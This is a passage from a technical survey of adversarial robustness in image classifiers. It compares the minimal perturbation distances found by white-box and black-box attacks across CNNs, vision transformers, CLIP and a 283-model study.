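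Suppose the image is at (0, 0), the boundary is a horizontal line at height 3, and the first stage ends on the boundary at (4, 3), a distance of 5 from the image. With a target distortion of 4, the attack moves to (2.65, 3). With a target of 3.6, it moves to (1.99, 3). Any target below 3 takes it to (0, 3), the closest point on the boundary, whereas DeepFool would have stopped at the first crossing.

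The original boundary projection attack used the same step length for every image, which is too long for images near the boundary and too short for distant ones. Maho and colleagues estimate the distance to the boundary, to first order, by dividing the loss at the image by the norm of its gradient. They then set the step length so that a third of the available steps would cover that distance. On one EfficientNet, boundary projection, the Carlini-Wagner attack and projected gradient descent all reached the same half-distortion when given enough gradient computations, and boundary projection needed the fewest. The figures are therefore less likely to reflect a weakness of one attack, though the check covered only one model.

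### AlexNet against its successors

The table gives results for 11 of the 16 models. NoisyStudent and AdvProp are training methods, explained below. At this resolution, an ℓ2 norm on the 0 to 1 scale is 1.52 times the RMS distortion in grey levels.

| Model | Clean accuracy on 1,000 images | White-box half-distortion (grey levels) | The same as an ℓ2 norm (0 to 1 scale) | Black-box half-distortion (grey levels) |
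| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.8% | 0.19 | 0.29 | 2.17 |
| VGG16 | 74.9% | 0.09 | 0.14 | 2.44 |
| DualPathNetwork 68b | 83.8% | 0.08 | 0.12 | 3.82 |
| SE-ResNeXt-50 | 85.9% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 5.01 |
| ResNet-50, torchvision | 77.9% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.77 |
| ResNet-50, timm | 80.5% | 0.15 | 0.23 | 4.35 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 60.8% | 2.56 | 3.90 | 9.88 |
| EfficientNet | 82.8% | 0.17 | 0.26 | 3.56 |
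| EfficientNet EdgeTPU | 82.8% | 0.15 | 0.23 | 3.16 |
| EfficientNet NoisyStudent | 82.7% | 0.19 | 0.29 | 2.37 |
| EfficientNet AdvProp | 84.3% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 4.35 |

The other five models had white-box half-distortions between 0.09 and 0.14. AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate network, therefore needed larger perturbations than 12 of the other 15 models. NoisyStudent needed perturbations of the same size, and the only two models that needed larger ones had been trained on adversarial examples.

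The decline here depends on AlexNet alone, although it resembles the one that Su and colleagues reported in 2018. Across the 14 models trained without adversarial examples, the correlation between accuracy and white-box half-distortion is about −0.3, but removing AlexNet changes it to about +0.3. With so few models, neither figure is clearly different from zero. VGG16 was among the most robust networks on the 2018 frontier, where the attacks aimed at random labels, but it ranks near the bottom here, where any wrong label counts.

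### What the training recipes changed

The two ResNet-50s without adversarial training have the same layers and number of parameters, but the one from timm, another library of trained models, needed perturbations 50% larger. It was also more accurate, so its training recipe improved both robustness and accuracy. Hugging Face's *timm documentation* describes a ResNet-50 recipe that reaches 79.04% accuracy, and timm's configuration file for the network on Hugging Face points to weights with a matching tag. These are probably the weights tested in *ROBIC*.

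That recipe uses data augmentation, or training on randomly altered photographs. For each photograph, the network is trained on the original and two copies altered by RandAugment, which applies random operations such as rotations and contrast changes. An extra term in the loss penalises the network when its predictions for the three versions differ. This trains the network to be less sensitive to changes in the image, which may be why the distances grew, but this comparison did not test that by training the network with and without the term.

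Training recipes kept improving afterwards. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) brought an unchanged ResNet-50 to 80.4% accuracy, and PyTorch's *How to train state of the art models using TorchVision latest primitives* gives 80.9%, more than 4.7 points above torchvision's earlier version. The choice of weights can change both accuracy and the size of the minimal perturbation, so a survey that lists "ResNet-50" without naming the weights omits relevant information.

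AdvProp, introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019), uses adversarial examples to raise accuracy on ordinary images. Mixing the two kinds of image in training usually lowers accuracy. The paper attributes this to batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network by their average and spread over the current batch of images. Adversarial images have different statistics from ordinary ones, so averaging over both suits neither. AdvProp gives adversarial images their own normalisation layers and shares all other layers. After training, it discards the extra layers, which leaves a network with the same structure as an ordinary EfficientNet.

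AdvProp raised the half-distortion from 0.17 to 0.31 grey levels, a factor of 1.8. (The twofold range among the four EfficientNets includes the EdgeTPU model, which has slightly more parameters and so isn't quite the same design.) Although AdvProp trained on perturbations of up to 1 to 4 grey levels at every pixel value, the finished network loses half its accuracy at an RMS distortion of a third of a level. It did not learn to resist the perturbations it trained on, perhaps because the layers that handled them were removed after training. Ordinary adversarial training, which has no separate layers for perturbed images, raised ResNet-50's half-distortion to 2.56 levels but lowered its accuracy by 17 to 20 points.

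NoisyStudent adds unlabelled photographs to the training data. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) trained a "teacher" network on ImageNet and used it to label 300 million photographs. They then trained a "student" network on ImageNet and the photographs with the more confident labels. The student had to reproduce the teacher's labels under noise from RandAugment and from randomly switching off units and whole layers.

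In *ROBIC* the gain over the ordinary EfficientNet was small, from 0.17 to 0.19. With about 830 correctly labelled images, each median has a sampling error of roughly 5%, so the difference is only modest evidence of an improvement. Xie and colleagues also found a gain on a much larger EfficientNet, where the method raised accuracy from 1.1% to 4.4% under a ten-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 16 grey levels. An attack with that budget succeeds on nearly every image, so these accuracies are little guide to the size of the smallest perturbation.

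Neither comparison separates the effect of the extra photographs from that of the noise. Xie and colleagues did separate them for clean accuracy, on a mid-sized EfficientNet. Extra photographs without noise on them raised accuracy from 84.0% to 84.3%, and adding the noise raised it to 85.1%. The AdvProp experiments also measured the effect of augmentation on accuracy but not on distance. An automatically chosen set of alterations raised the smallest EfficientNet's accuracy by 0.5 points.

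Many recent recipes also use label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct label a probability of, say, 90% instead of 100%. This discourages the network from scoring the correct label far above the others, which by itself would shrink the distance to the boundary. It may also make the gradients smaller, which would increase the distance, so the net effect is hard to predict. No pair of models in *ROBIC* isolates the effect of label smoothing. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark for studying such effects, aims to compare more than ten training techniques and 49 human-designed architectures on equal terms, and its tests include adversarial perturbations.

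The accuracies in *ROBIC* call for some caution. AdvProp's published accuracy for the smallest EfficientNet is at most 77.6%, but *ROBIC* reports 84.3% on its 1,000 photographs. Chance can't explain the gap, since the standard error for a random sample of that size is about 1.3 points. An easy set of photographs is a less likely explanation because the figures for AlexNet and ResNet-50 are within about two points of published ones. The half-distortion uses only images the model classifies correctly, so the accuracies don't affect it directly, but whatever raised them may also have affected the distances.

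### Attacks that see only the label

A black-box attack doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on two small networks trained with defensive distillation, which makes the gradients of the loss vanish. The fast gradient sign method failed completely, but the Boundary Attack succeeded with perturbations only 8% larger than for the undefended network on handwritten digits and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10.

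The cost is the number of predictions, or queries, that the attack requests from the network. For ResNet-50 the Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million per image, while DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradients. *ROBIC* therefore uses a faster attack, which Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, designed to work with between a few hundred and a thousand queries. Other attacks of the time spent most of their queries on estimating the gradient at the boundary, and SurFree spends them on trying new directions:

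1. Add noise to the photograph until the label changes, then search along the straight line back to the photograph for the boundary. Call the distance of this boundary point d.
2. Pick a random direction at right angles to the current perturbation.
3. Tilt the perturbation towards the new direction by an angle θ and shorten it to d × cos θ. Try 30° each way, then 20°, then 10°.
4. If the label is still wrong at one of these angles, refine the angle by binary search and keep the shorter perturbation. If all six trials fail, drop the direction and make the largest angle slightly smaller.

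From a distance of 10, a successful tilt of 30° reduces the distance to 8.66, and a tilt of 10° reduces it to 9.85. If the boundary is flat, the best tilt leads to the closest boundary point in the plane of the two directions, and trying every direction would reach the true minimum. No realistic number of queries can cover all 150,528 dimensions.

The black-box half-distortions are so much larger largely because the attack's limited queries let it try only a small fraction of the possible directions. *ROBIC* gives their average ratio to the white-box figures as 20, though the ratios in its results average about 26. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows that when an attacker can combine only m random directions out of d, the smallest perturbation near a flat boundary is about √(d/m) times the true minimum. On VGG-19 this formula was accurate to within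 4% on average, for m as small as d/100. *ROBIC* allows SurFree 5,000 queries, and each direction takes roughly 6 to 16, so the attack tries about 300 to 800 directions. The formula then predicts a ratio of about 14 to 22.

Black-box attacks find smaller perturbations when they are allowed more queries. In Maho and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, SurFree's mean distortion fell from 6.7 grey levels after 1,000 queries to 1.8 after 10,000, and QEBA's was 1.4 after 10,000. With 1.2 million queries, the Boundary Attack reached a median of 0.08 levels on ResNet-50, close to DeepFool's 0.07, whereas *ROBIC* reports 2.77 for its torchvision version of the network. The black-box half-distortion therefore measures how small a perturbation an attacker can find with 5,000 queries, and is a very loose upper bound on the minimal perturbation.

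The ratio ranges from 4 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 11 for AlexNet to 48 for DualPathNetwork 68b. If every boundary were flat and SurFree's directions were truly random, it would be the same for all models and the two rankings would agree. AlexNet is near the top of the white-box ranking but last in the black-box one, where the more accurate models generally do better. Among the 14 models not trained on adversarial examples, the correlation between the two measures is only about −0.2, although Maho and colleagues describe them as negatively correlated.

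*ROBIC* also interprets the difference between its white-box and black-box results in two opposite ways. Its discussion takes the white-box figure as the distance to the boundary and the black-box figure as a sign of the boundary's complexity, but its conclusion swaps the two. The first reading fits the definitions better, since the white-box attack comes much closer to the nearest boundary point. SurFree's choice of directions may also matter. It builds them mostly from coarse patterns, which cut the mean distortion on ResNet-18 after 1,000 queries by about 40% compared with random pixel noise. A network that is unusually sensitive to coarse patterns would then look weak under SurFree even if its nearest boundary were relatively far away. The Boundary Attack, which used far more queries, ranked VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 in the same order as DeepFool, so the disagreement between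 *ROBIC*'s two rankings may come more from the query limit than from the networks.

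## 2021 to 2024: vision transformers and pretraining on larger datasets

The 18 networks of the 2018 survey are all convolutional. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each value in an early layer depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels. Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, cut the image into square patches, usually 16 pixels wide. An image of 224 by 224 pixels then gives 196 patches, and the network turns the 768 values of each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding. Self-attention updates each embedding with a weighted average over all the patches, using weights that depend on the image, so distant parts of the image can influence each other from the first layer.

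Vision transformers tend to overfit ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, so most versions first train on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million photographs in some 21,000 categories, and then on the usual 1,000 categories. If such a transformer is more robust than an ordinary ResNet, the reason could be either its design or the extra photographs.

### Distances for transformers and ResNets

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) tested ten models with the untargeted Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks, using photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. All the models take 224-pixel images, so the ℓ2 norms of their perturbations are directly comparable. In the model names, B and L stand for "base" and "large", and 16 is the patch width. Like vision transformers, the Mixer models work on patches, but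 they combine them with fixed weights instead of self-attention.

| Model | Pretraining | Clean accuracy (ImageNet) | Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 norm | DeepFool ℓ2 norm | Smaller of the two as RMS distortion (grey levels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 81.4% | 0.468 | 0.425 | 0.28 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 82.9% | 0.459 | 0.548 | 0.30 |
| ViT-B/16 | none | 76.7% | 0.408 | 0.308 | 0.20 |
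| ViT-L/16 | none | 72.8% | 0.335 | 0.261 | 0.17 |
| Mixer-B/16 | none | 76.5% | 0.375 | 0.339 | 0.22 |
| Mixer-L/16 | none | 71.8% | 0.297 | 0.377 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-18 | none | 69.8% | 0.302 | 0.237 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.1% | 0.371 | 0.287 | 0.19 |
| ResNet-18 | about a billion images | 73.3% | 0.295 | 0.132 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50 | about a billion images | 81.2% | 0.380 | 0.149 | 0.10 |

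The pretrained ViT-B/16 needed perturbations 26% larger than the ordinary ResNet-50 did under the Carlini-Wagner attack, and 48% larger under DeepFool. The ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone needed perturbations only 10% and 7% larger than ResNet-50 did. Most of the gap therefore appeared only with pretraining on extra photographs, although the two versions of ViT-B/16 may also differ in other training details.

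The ViT-L/16 without pretraining needed perturbations about 10% smaller on average than ResNet-50, but its lower accuracy may explain the difference. It labelled 79% of the competition photographs correctly, compared with 93% for ResNet-50. If the averages count misclassified images as zero, dividing each by the model's accuracy gives the average for correctly labelled images, which is about 6% larger for ViT-L/16.

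The two attacks' results differ most for the ResNets pretrained on about a billion Instagram images, with hashtags as rough labels. This pretraining barely changed the distance that the Carlini-Wagner attack found for ResNet-50 (0.371 without it and 0.380 with it), but it nearly halved the distance that DeepFool found, from 0.287 to 0.149. Both distances are upper bounds on the minimum, so the Carlini-Wagner figure for the pretrained ResNet-50 is at least 2.5 times the true minimum. DeepFool found smaller perturbations than the Carlini-Wagner attack for eight of the models, but larger ones for Mixer-L/16 and the pretrained ViT-L/16.

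Benz and colleagues also ran the black-box Boundary Attack on 100 images. It found much larger perturbations for the pretrained transformers, with an ℓ2 norm of 3.98 for ViT-B/16 compared with 1.74 for ResNet-50. These norms are about nine and six times the respective DeepFool figures, so they reflect the difficulty of the search more than the distance to the boundary.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 grey levels, a 20-step projected gradient attack caused errors on 26% of the images that Mixer-L/16 had labelled correctly, 30% for the ViT-L/16 without pretraining and 31% for ResNet-50. As a share of all images, the misclassified images were 41%, 45% and 36% at this budget, and 67%, 77% and 86% at 0.3 levels. These overall shares include images that the models mislabel without any perturbation, which are 20%, 21% and 7% of the total. ResNet-50 has the lowest overall share at 0.1 levels because it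 makes fewer of these errors.

The size of the minimal perturbation varied greatly between categories. At a perturbation size of 0.3 levels, the pretrained ViT-L/16 mislabelled every validation photograph of the category "screen" and none of "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid. The transformers and Mixers did better than the ResNets in more than 945 of the 1,000 categories, so their lead does not come from a few unusual categories.

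Benz and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are easier to fool than transformers partly because convolution treats every position alike. They trained three small networks to distinguish two grey images, one with a vertical black stripe in the centre and one with a horizontal stripe. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 12.6 to fool the convolutional network, 25.1 for a fully connected one and 27.8 for a transformer. The perturbation for the convolutional network consisted of stripes repeated across the image.

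Repetition could help an attacker because spreading a change over many positions reduces its ℓ2 norm. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for a stripe over n positions, and the total has to change by T. Changing one position by T gives an ℓ2 norm of T, while changing all n positions by T/n gives √n × T/n = T/√n. However, two artificial images are very little evidence about ImageNet. Another attack, DDN, needed a norm of 60 for the same transformer, so at least one of the attacks was evidently far from the minimum.

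### Fine detail, coarse patterns and added modules

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, attribute the transformers' advantage to their greater reliance on coarse patterns. They argue that convolutional networks rely on fine details such as edges and lines, which correlate with the labels but are easily disrupted.

Their test separates the fine and coarse parts of a perturbation:

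1. Compute a perturbation with 40 steps of projected gradient descent.
2. Rewrite it as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, with a discrete cosine transform.
3. Keep only the coarsest patterns (a 32 by 32 block of the 224 by 224) or only the finer ones (a 192 by 192 block).
4. Convert the result back into pixels, add it to the photograph and check the label.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.003, or 0.77 grey levels, the fine patterns alone reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 17% but ViT-B/16's only to 53%. The coarse patterns alone left both at about 65%. These results support the explanation but overstate the effect, because the filter acts after the attack has finished. It removes more from a perturbation that was already mostly coarse, and what remains is not the strongest attack possible using only fine patterns.

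Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, avoided this problem by restricting the search itself to a band of frequencies. Searching only the highest frequencies worked better than an unrestricted search on ResNet-50, but it was the least effective option they tried on ViT-B/16. The two kinds of network do seem to be sensitive to different frequencies.

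Designers soon added modules that help transformers pick up local detail, and Shao and colleagues found that these modules raised accuracy but lowered robustness. The table gives results for 11 of their 20 models at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level. AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, projected gradient descent | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
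| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 55.4% | 48.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 76.7% | 63.4% | 59.8% |
| ViT-B/16 behind ResNet layers | 84.0% | 45.5% | 27.7% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1% | 37.1% | 12.9% |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2% | 47.7% | 20.8% |
| Swin-S | 81.8% | 40.0% | 7.9% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 42.4% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% |
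| ResNet-50, about a billion images | 81.2% | 24.7% | 8.1% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 26.3% | 16.7% |

Putting ResNet layers in front of ViT-B/16 raised its accuracy by 8 points but lowered its robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 12 points. T2T-ViT repeatedly merges neighbouring patches before the transformer layers, and Swin limits self-attention to small windows. Both are more accurate than ViT-B/16 but much easier to fool. T2T-ViT was more robust with 24 layers than with 14, which Shao and colleagues take as a sign that a larger proportion of transformer layers improves robustness. The 24-layer model also has wider layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that proportion.

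"Transformers" is therefore too broad a category. Swin-S is clearly more robust than ResNet-50 under projected gradient descent but less robust under AutoAttack, which cuts its accuracy from 40.0% to 7.9%. Results from projected gradient descent alone would have suggested that transformers in general are more robust, when the advantage belongs mainly to the plain design.

Clean accuracy is also a poor predictor of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with a correlation of about 0.1 across all 20 models. The least robust models include both small convolutional networks such as MobileNet, with 71.9% clean and 7.8% robust accuracy, and accurate recent models such as Swin-S.

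The most robust model was a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet with sharpness-aware training, which optimizes for weights where the loss stays low even after a small worst-case change to them. This training put it 20 points ahead of the version pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger difference than most of those between architectures in the table.

The plain transformer also has higher certified robustness. Shao and colleagues used randomised smoothing with a denoising network in front of each model, and certified 39.7% of images for ViT-S/16 and 26.8% for ResNet-50 at an ℓ2 norm of 0.5. Much of the gap comes from accuracy on noisy images after denoising, which was 64.8% for the transformer and 47.8% for the ResNet. The certified norm is larger than the distances Benz and colleagues found for most ordinary networks, which is possible because the guarantee covers the averaged, denoised classifier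 rather than the network alone.

### Matching the training

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that such comparisons were unfair. Researchers had compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters to a ViT-B with 86 million, and the models also differed in training data, training length and data augmentation. Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S, a small transformer with 22 million parameters, only on ImageNet, for 100 passes through the dataset. The ResNet-50 reached 76.9% accuracy and the DeiT-S 76.8%.

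| ℓ∞ budget | ResNet-50, robust accuracy | DeiT-S, robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 (0.26 grey levels) | 17.8% | 22.1% |
| 4/255 (4 grey levels) | 0% | 0% |

Bai and colleagues concluded that transformers are no more robust than convolutional networks, but the table doesn't support this for ordinary training. At the budget of 4 levels, both networks score zero, so the results don't show which has the larger distances. At the smaller budget, DeiT-S leads by 4.3 points, while the sampling error of each figure is only about 0.2 points with 50,000 test images. The evidence for equal robustness comes from the versions that Bai and colleagues trained on adversarial examples.

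The 4.3 points may still come from training. DeiT-S was trained with three kinds of strong augmentation, RandAugment, MixUp (which blends pairs of photographs) and CutMix (which pastes part of one into another), while ResNet-50 had none and used a different optimiser. Under another attack, which pastes optimised textures over up to a tenth of the picture, ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S 47.7%, but training ResNet-50 with RandAugment and CutMix raised its accuracy to 52.4%. This doesn't show that augmentation would close the gap for small perturbations, because resisting a pasted patch is close to what CutMix trains a network to do.

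Matching the training can put one design at a disadvantage. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) points out that Bai and colleagues cut DeiT's usual 300 passes over the training data to 100 and dropped some of its augmentation, which made it perform significantly worse. Pinto and colleagues prefer to compare each design at its best. Shao and colleagues did this and found 43.1% robust accuracy for a DeiT-S trained with its full recipe, including distillation from a convolutional network. That is about twice the figure for the shortened recipe at the same perturbation budget.

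Pinto and colleagues found "no clear winner" between transformers and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers, on unusual photographs and on how well confidence matches accuracy. They ran no adversarial attacks. Shao and colleagues found that ConvNeXt-S is much closer in adversarial robustness to Swin-S than to the plain ViTs, so the main difference is again not between convolution and attention.

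### How the ranking changes with the attack

The strength of an attack also affects the verdict. Kim and colleagues tested ResNets and transformers over a wide range of strengths, which they express as a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. The RMS distortion in grey levels is

255 / 10^(ratio/20),

so 40 decibels corresponds to 2.55 levels, 45 to 1.43 and 50 to 0.81. With the fast gradient sign method, DeiT-S was more robust than both ResNets above 40 decibels, but about equally vulnerable at 30 to 35, where the distortion is 4.5 to 8 levels. The minimal perturbations of ordinary networks lie far beyond the other end of this range, at a tenth to a third of a level, or roughly 58 to 68 decibels.

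Kim and colleagues then compared attacks on an image's pixels with attacks on its Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). They optimised perturbations of the pixels, the magnitudes or the phases, each time balancing the classifier's loss against the ℓ2 size of the change in the image. The pixel attack worked best on the ResNets, while the phase attack worked best on the plain ViTs and Swin-B. Where success rates were high, the transformers were more vulnerable than the ResNets to both phase and magnitude attacks. Above 45 to 50 decibels, the ViTs and DeiT-S were no longer more vulnerable than the ResNets.

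Any change to an image's phases is also a change to its pixels, so the pixel attack could in principle have found the same perturbation. If it did worse at equal ℓ2 size, it missed a smaller perturbation. Some of the transformers' apparent advantage may therefore reflect attacks that work better on convolutional networks. However, Kim and colleagues' pixel attack was not especially thorough, since it stopped after five steps without improvement. The effect also appeared mainly at distortions well above the typical minimum, so it casts more doubt on the distances measured for the hardest images than on the median.

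*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) allowed unlimited changes within a single patch, 1/196 of the picture. The attack picks the patch that receives the most attention from the others, then alters it to raise the loss and draw still more attention. DeiT-S was 18.7 points more robust than ResNet-50 under projected gradient descent at 0.001, but 16.3 points less robust under the one-patch attack. A one-patch perturbation covers a small area but may be very large in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, so this result is consistent with the earlier distances. However, it rules out the claim that transformers are more robust under every norm.

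Fu and colleagues agree with Shao and colleagues that local modules have a drawback. Transformers with windowed attention or convolutional layers were more accurate than plain ones but easier to fool, although in these tests they still did better than convolutional networks of similar size.

### The same architecture with and without pretraining

In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) held the architecture fixed to separate the effect of data from that of design. This comparison was part of ARES-Bench, a benchmark of 55 ImageNet models. For each of 1,000 validation photographs, they used binary search to find the smallest ℓ∞ budget at which the attack succeeded, then compared the models' robustness-perturbation curves. They used AutoAttack for models without adversarial training.

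They chose whole curves because single budgets had produced contradictory claims. One earlier study had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks and another had found no difference, and Liu and colleagues trace the conflict to the budgets. In their own curves the plain ViTs held up best at larger budgets. Swin-B and T2T-ViT-24 started with higher accuracy and lost it faster. (The 2023 survey of 283 models also found an advantage for transformers.)

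Besides pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the benchmark includes two kinds of self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels. MoCo v3 trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. MAE hides most of an image's patches and trains the network to fill them in.

| Architecture | Pretraining | Clean accuracy without it | Clean accuracy with it | Effect on robustness |
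| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 75.8% | 84.6% | higher |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 75.2% | 85.8% | higher |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 83.8% | 85.8% | higher |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-21K | 83.4% | 85.1% | lower |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v3 | 75.9% | 74.6% | higher |
| ViT-B | MAE | 75.8% | 83.6% | unclear |

The entry for MAE is unclear because the paper's main text describes a negative effect, especially at large budgets, while its appendix describes an improvement.

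The extra photographs raised accuracy in all four comparisons and robustness in three. With MoCo v3, accuracy fell slightly while robustness rose. Whether accuracy and robustness rise together can therefore depend on the training method, even when the architecture is fixed. The pretrained ViT-L had the best robustness curve of all the models without adversarial training and was also among the most accurate, whereas the 2018 fits would predict lower robustness for more accurate models.

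Liu and colleagues suggest that ViT gains from pretraining because it builds in few assumptions about images, so it learns misleading features when data is limited. This fits the large rise in ViT's accuracy, but it does not explain why ConvNeXt, which has convolution built in and was already at 83.8%, also gained robustness while Swin lost it.

Other measurements of ImageNet-21K pretraining point to a modest benefit at most. Benz and colleagues found that it raised the ℓ2 distance needed to fool ViT-B/16 by 15% or 38%, depending on the attack. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the gain nearly vanished. Projected gradient descent at 0.3 levels changed the labels of 60% of the images that the pretrained model had classified correctly, compared with 63% for the model without pretraining. At 0.5 levels, the figure was 85% for both. Kim and colleagues found the pretrained ViT-B more robust at distortions above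 1.4 levels and more vulnerable at smaller ones, particularly to changes in the pixels. Typical minimal perturbations are well below 1.4 levels, so this result suggests that pretraining may even reduce them.

The evidence for ResNets is more consistent and suggests that pretraining does not help. Shao and colleagues concluded that pretraining on ordinary images does not improve robustness, largely because two convolutional networks trained with 100 million and 940 million extra images did no better than ResNets trained without any. Under AutoAttack they did worse, with 6.5% and 8.1% robust accuracy against 13.2% for ResNet-50. This agrees with the DeepFool result, in which the distance halved for the ResNet-50 pretrained on the larger image set, and suggests that the Carlini-Wagner attack failed to find that network's nearest errors. The two networks with extra images were also trained on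 labels supplied by another network, so they differed from the ResNets in more than the number of images.

### CLIP

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from hundreds of millions of web images paired with text, and can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet. One network encodes the photograph, another encodes a description of each category, such as "a photo of a large dog", and the best match gives the label. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP with standard ImageNet models that have the same type of image network, and reports the median ℓ∞ distance over 1,000 validation photographs. These are the DeepFool results, with grey levels in brackets.

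| Image network | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, CLIP | Median distance, standard | Median distance, CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 59.9% | 0.0020 (0.51) | 0.0002 (0.05) |
| ResNet-101 | 76.2% | 62.3% | 0.0022 (0.56) | 0.0003 (0.08) |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7% | 63.4% | 0.0049 (1.25) | 0.0008 (0.20) |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 66.9% | 0.004 (1.02) | 0.0009 (0.23) |

CLIP's distances are smaller than the standard models' by a factor of about 10 for ResNet-50 and 4 for ViT-B/16. Part of this gap comes from CLIP's lower accuracy, because the medians include images that a model misclassifies before any perturbation. If those images count as zero and accuracy falls exponentially with the perturbation budget, as Maho and colleagues found for RMS distortion, the median is proportional to the logarithm of twice the accuracy on unperturbed images. The difference in accuracy alone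 would then make the standard ResNet-50's median 2.3 times CLIP's, and the standard ViT-B/16's 1.8 times. That would leave a factor of roughly 4 unexplained for ResNet-50 and 2.5 for ViT-B/16.

DeepFool probably overestimates these distances. Its median for the standard ViT-B/16 was one grey level, but Benz and colleagues' ViT-B/16 misclassified 64% of images under a projected gradient attack limited to 0.3 grey levels. In Wang and colleagues' own tests on the standard ViT-B/16, with a budget of 8 grey levels, DeepFool failed on 3.7% of the images and the basic iterative method on only 0.7%. If DeepFool overestimates distances more for standard networks than for CLIP, the true gap is narrower than the one in the table.

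CLIP may be more fragile than the standard models because it never trained to separate these 1,000 categories, which could leave the correct one scoring only slightly above the others. This is a more likely cause than the one Wang and colleagues give, the absence of adversarial examples from CLIP's pretraining, which can't explain the difference because the standard models didn't train on any either. The wording of the descriptions hardly matters, since automatically optimised ones left the distances almost unchanged.

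Two larger CLIP ResNets, with accuracies of 66.3% and 70.7%, had median distances of 0.0003 and 0.0005, compared with 0.0002 for the smallest. Under the same exponential assumption, their higher accuracy alone would raise the median by factors of 1.6 and 1.9. Given that the distances are rounded to one digit, this could explain most of the increase.

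## 2023 to 2025: 283 models and the finding that perturbations have grown

The comparisons of transformers with ResNets each covered at most a few dozen models. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested 283 models, about sixteen times as many as Su and colleagues did in 2018, and found that more accurate models need larger perturbations to fool them. They call a model's average ℓ2 distance over a set of test images its perturbation tolerance.

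| Group | Models | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional networks | 127 | VGG, ResNet, RegNet, ConvNeXt |
| Vision transformers | 123 | DeiT, Swin, XCiT, EVA |
| Hybrids of the two | 15 | VOLO, CoAtNet |
| Harmonized models, trained to rely on the same image regions as people | 14 | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 |
| Adversarially trained models | 4 | ResNet-50 |

Nearly all the models in the first three groups came with pretrained weights from the timm library. According to the code that Linsley and colleagues released, the exceptions are four baselines they trained themselves as controls for the harmonized models. The oldest family is VGG, from 2014, and AlexNet is not on the list.

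The 1,000 test photographs came from the ImageNet validation set, one from each category. The clean accuracies are each model's published figures and were not measured on these photographs.

### Three gradient steps and a binary search

The attack had to be fast enough for 283 models, and it had to give every pixel its own amount of change, because the team also wanted to know which parts of the picture the perturbation altered. That ruled out the fast gradient sign method, which changes all pixels equally, and the Carlini-Wagner attack was too slow. They chose projected gradient descent under the ℓ2 norm, with a binary search for the smallest budget ε that worked on each photograph, starting from limits of 0.001 and 10. At each budget the attack takes three steps of the form

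δ ← P(δ + α∇loss(f(x + δ), y)),

where y is the true label, α is the step size and P scales the perturbation back whenever its ℓ2 norm exceeds ε. Once the limits are closer together than a preset threshold, the attack runs a final time at the upper limit, and the ℓ2 norm of that change is the photograph's distance. After ten rounds the limits are less than 0.01 apart, and the whole procedure, including the final run, takes 33 gradients. For comparison, the example command from the 2018 survey used 50 gradients for a single budget, so these distances may be further above the true minimum. Linsley and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on every image for every model, and that each model took between 30 minutes and four hours.

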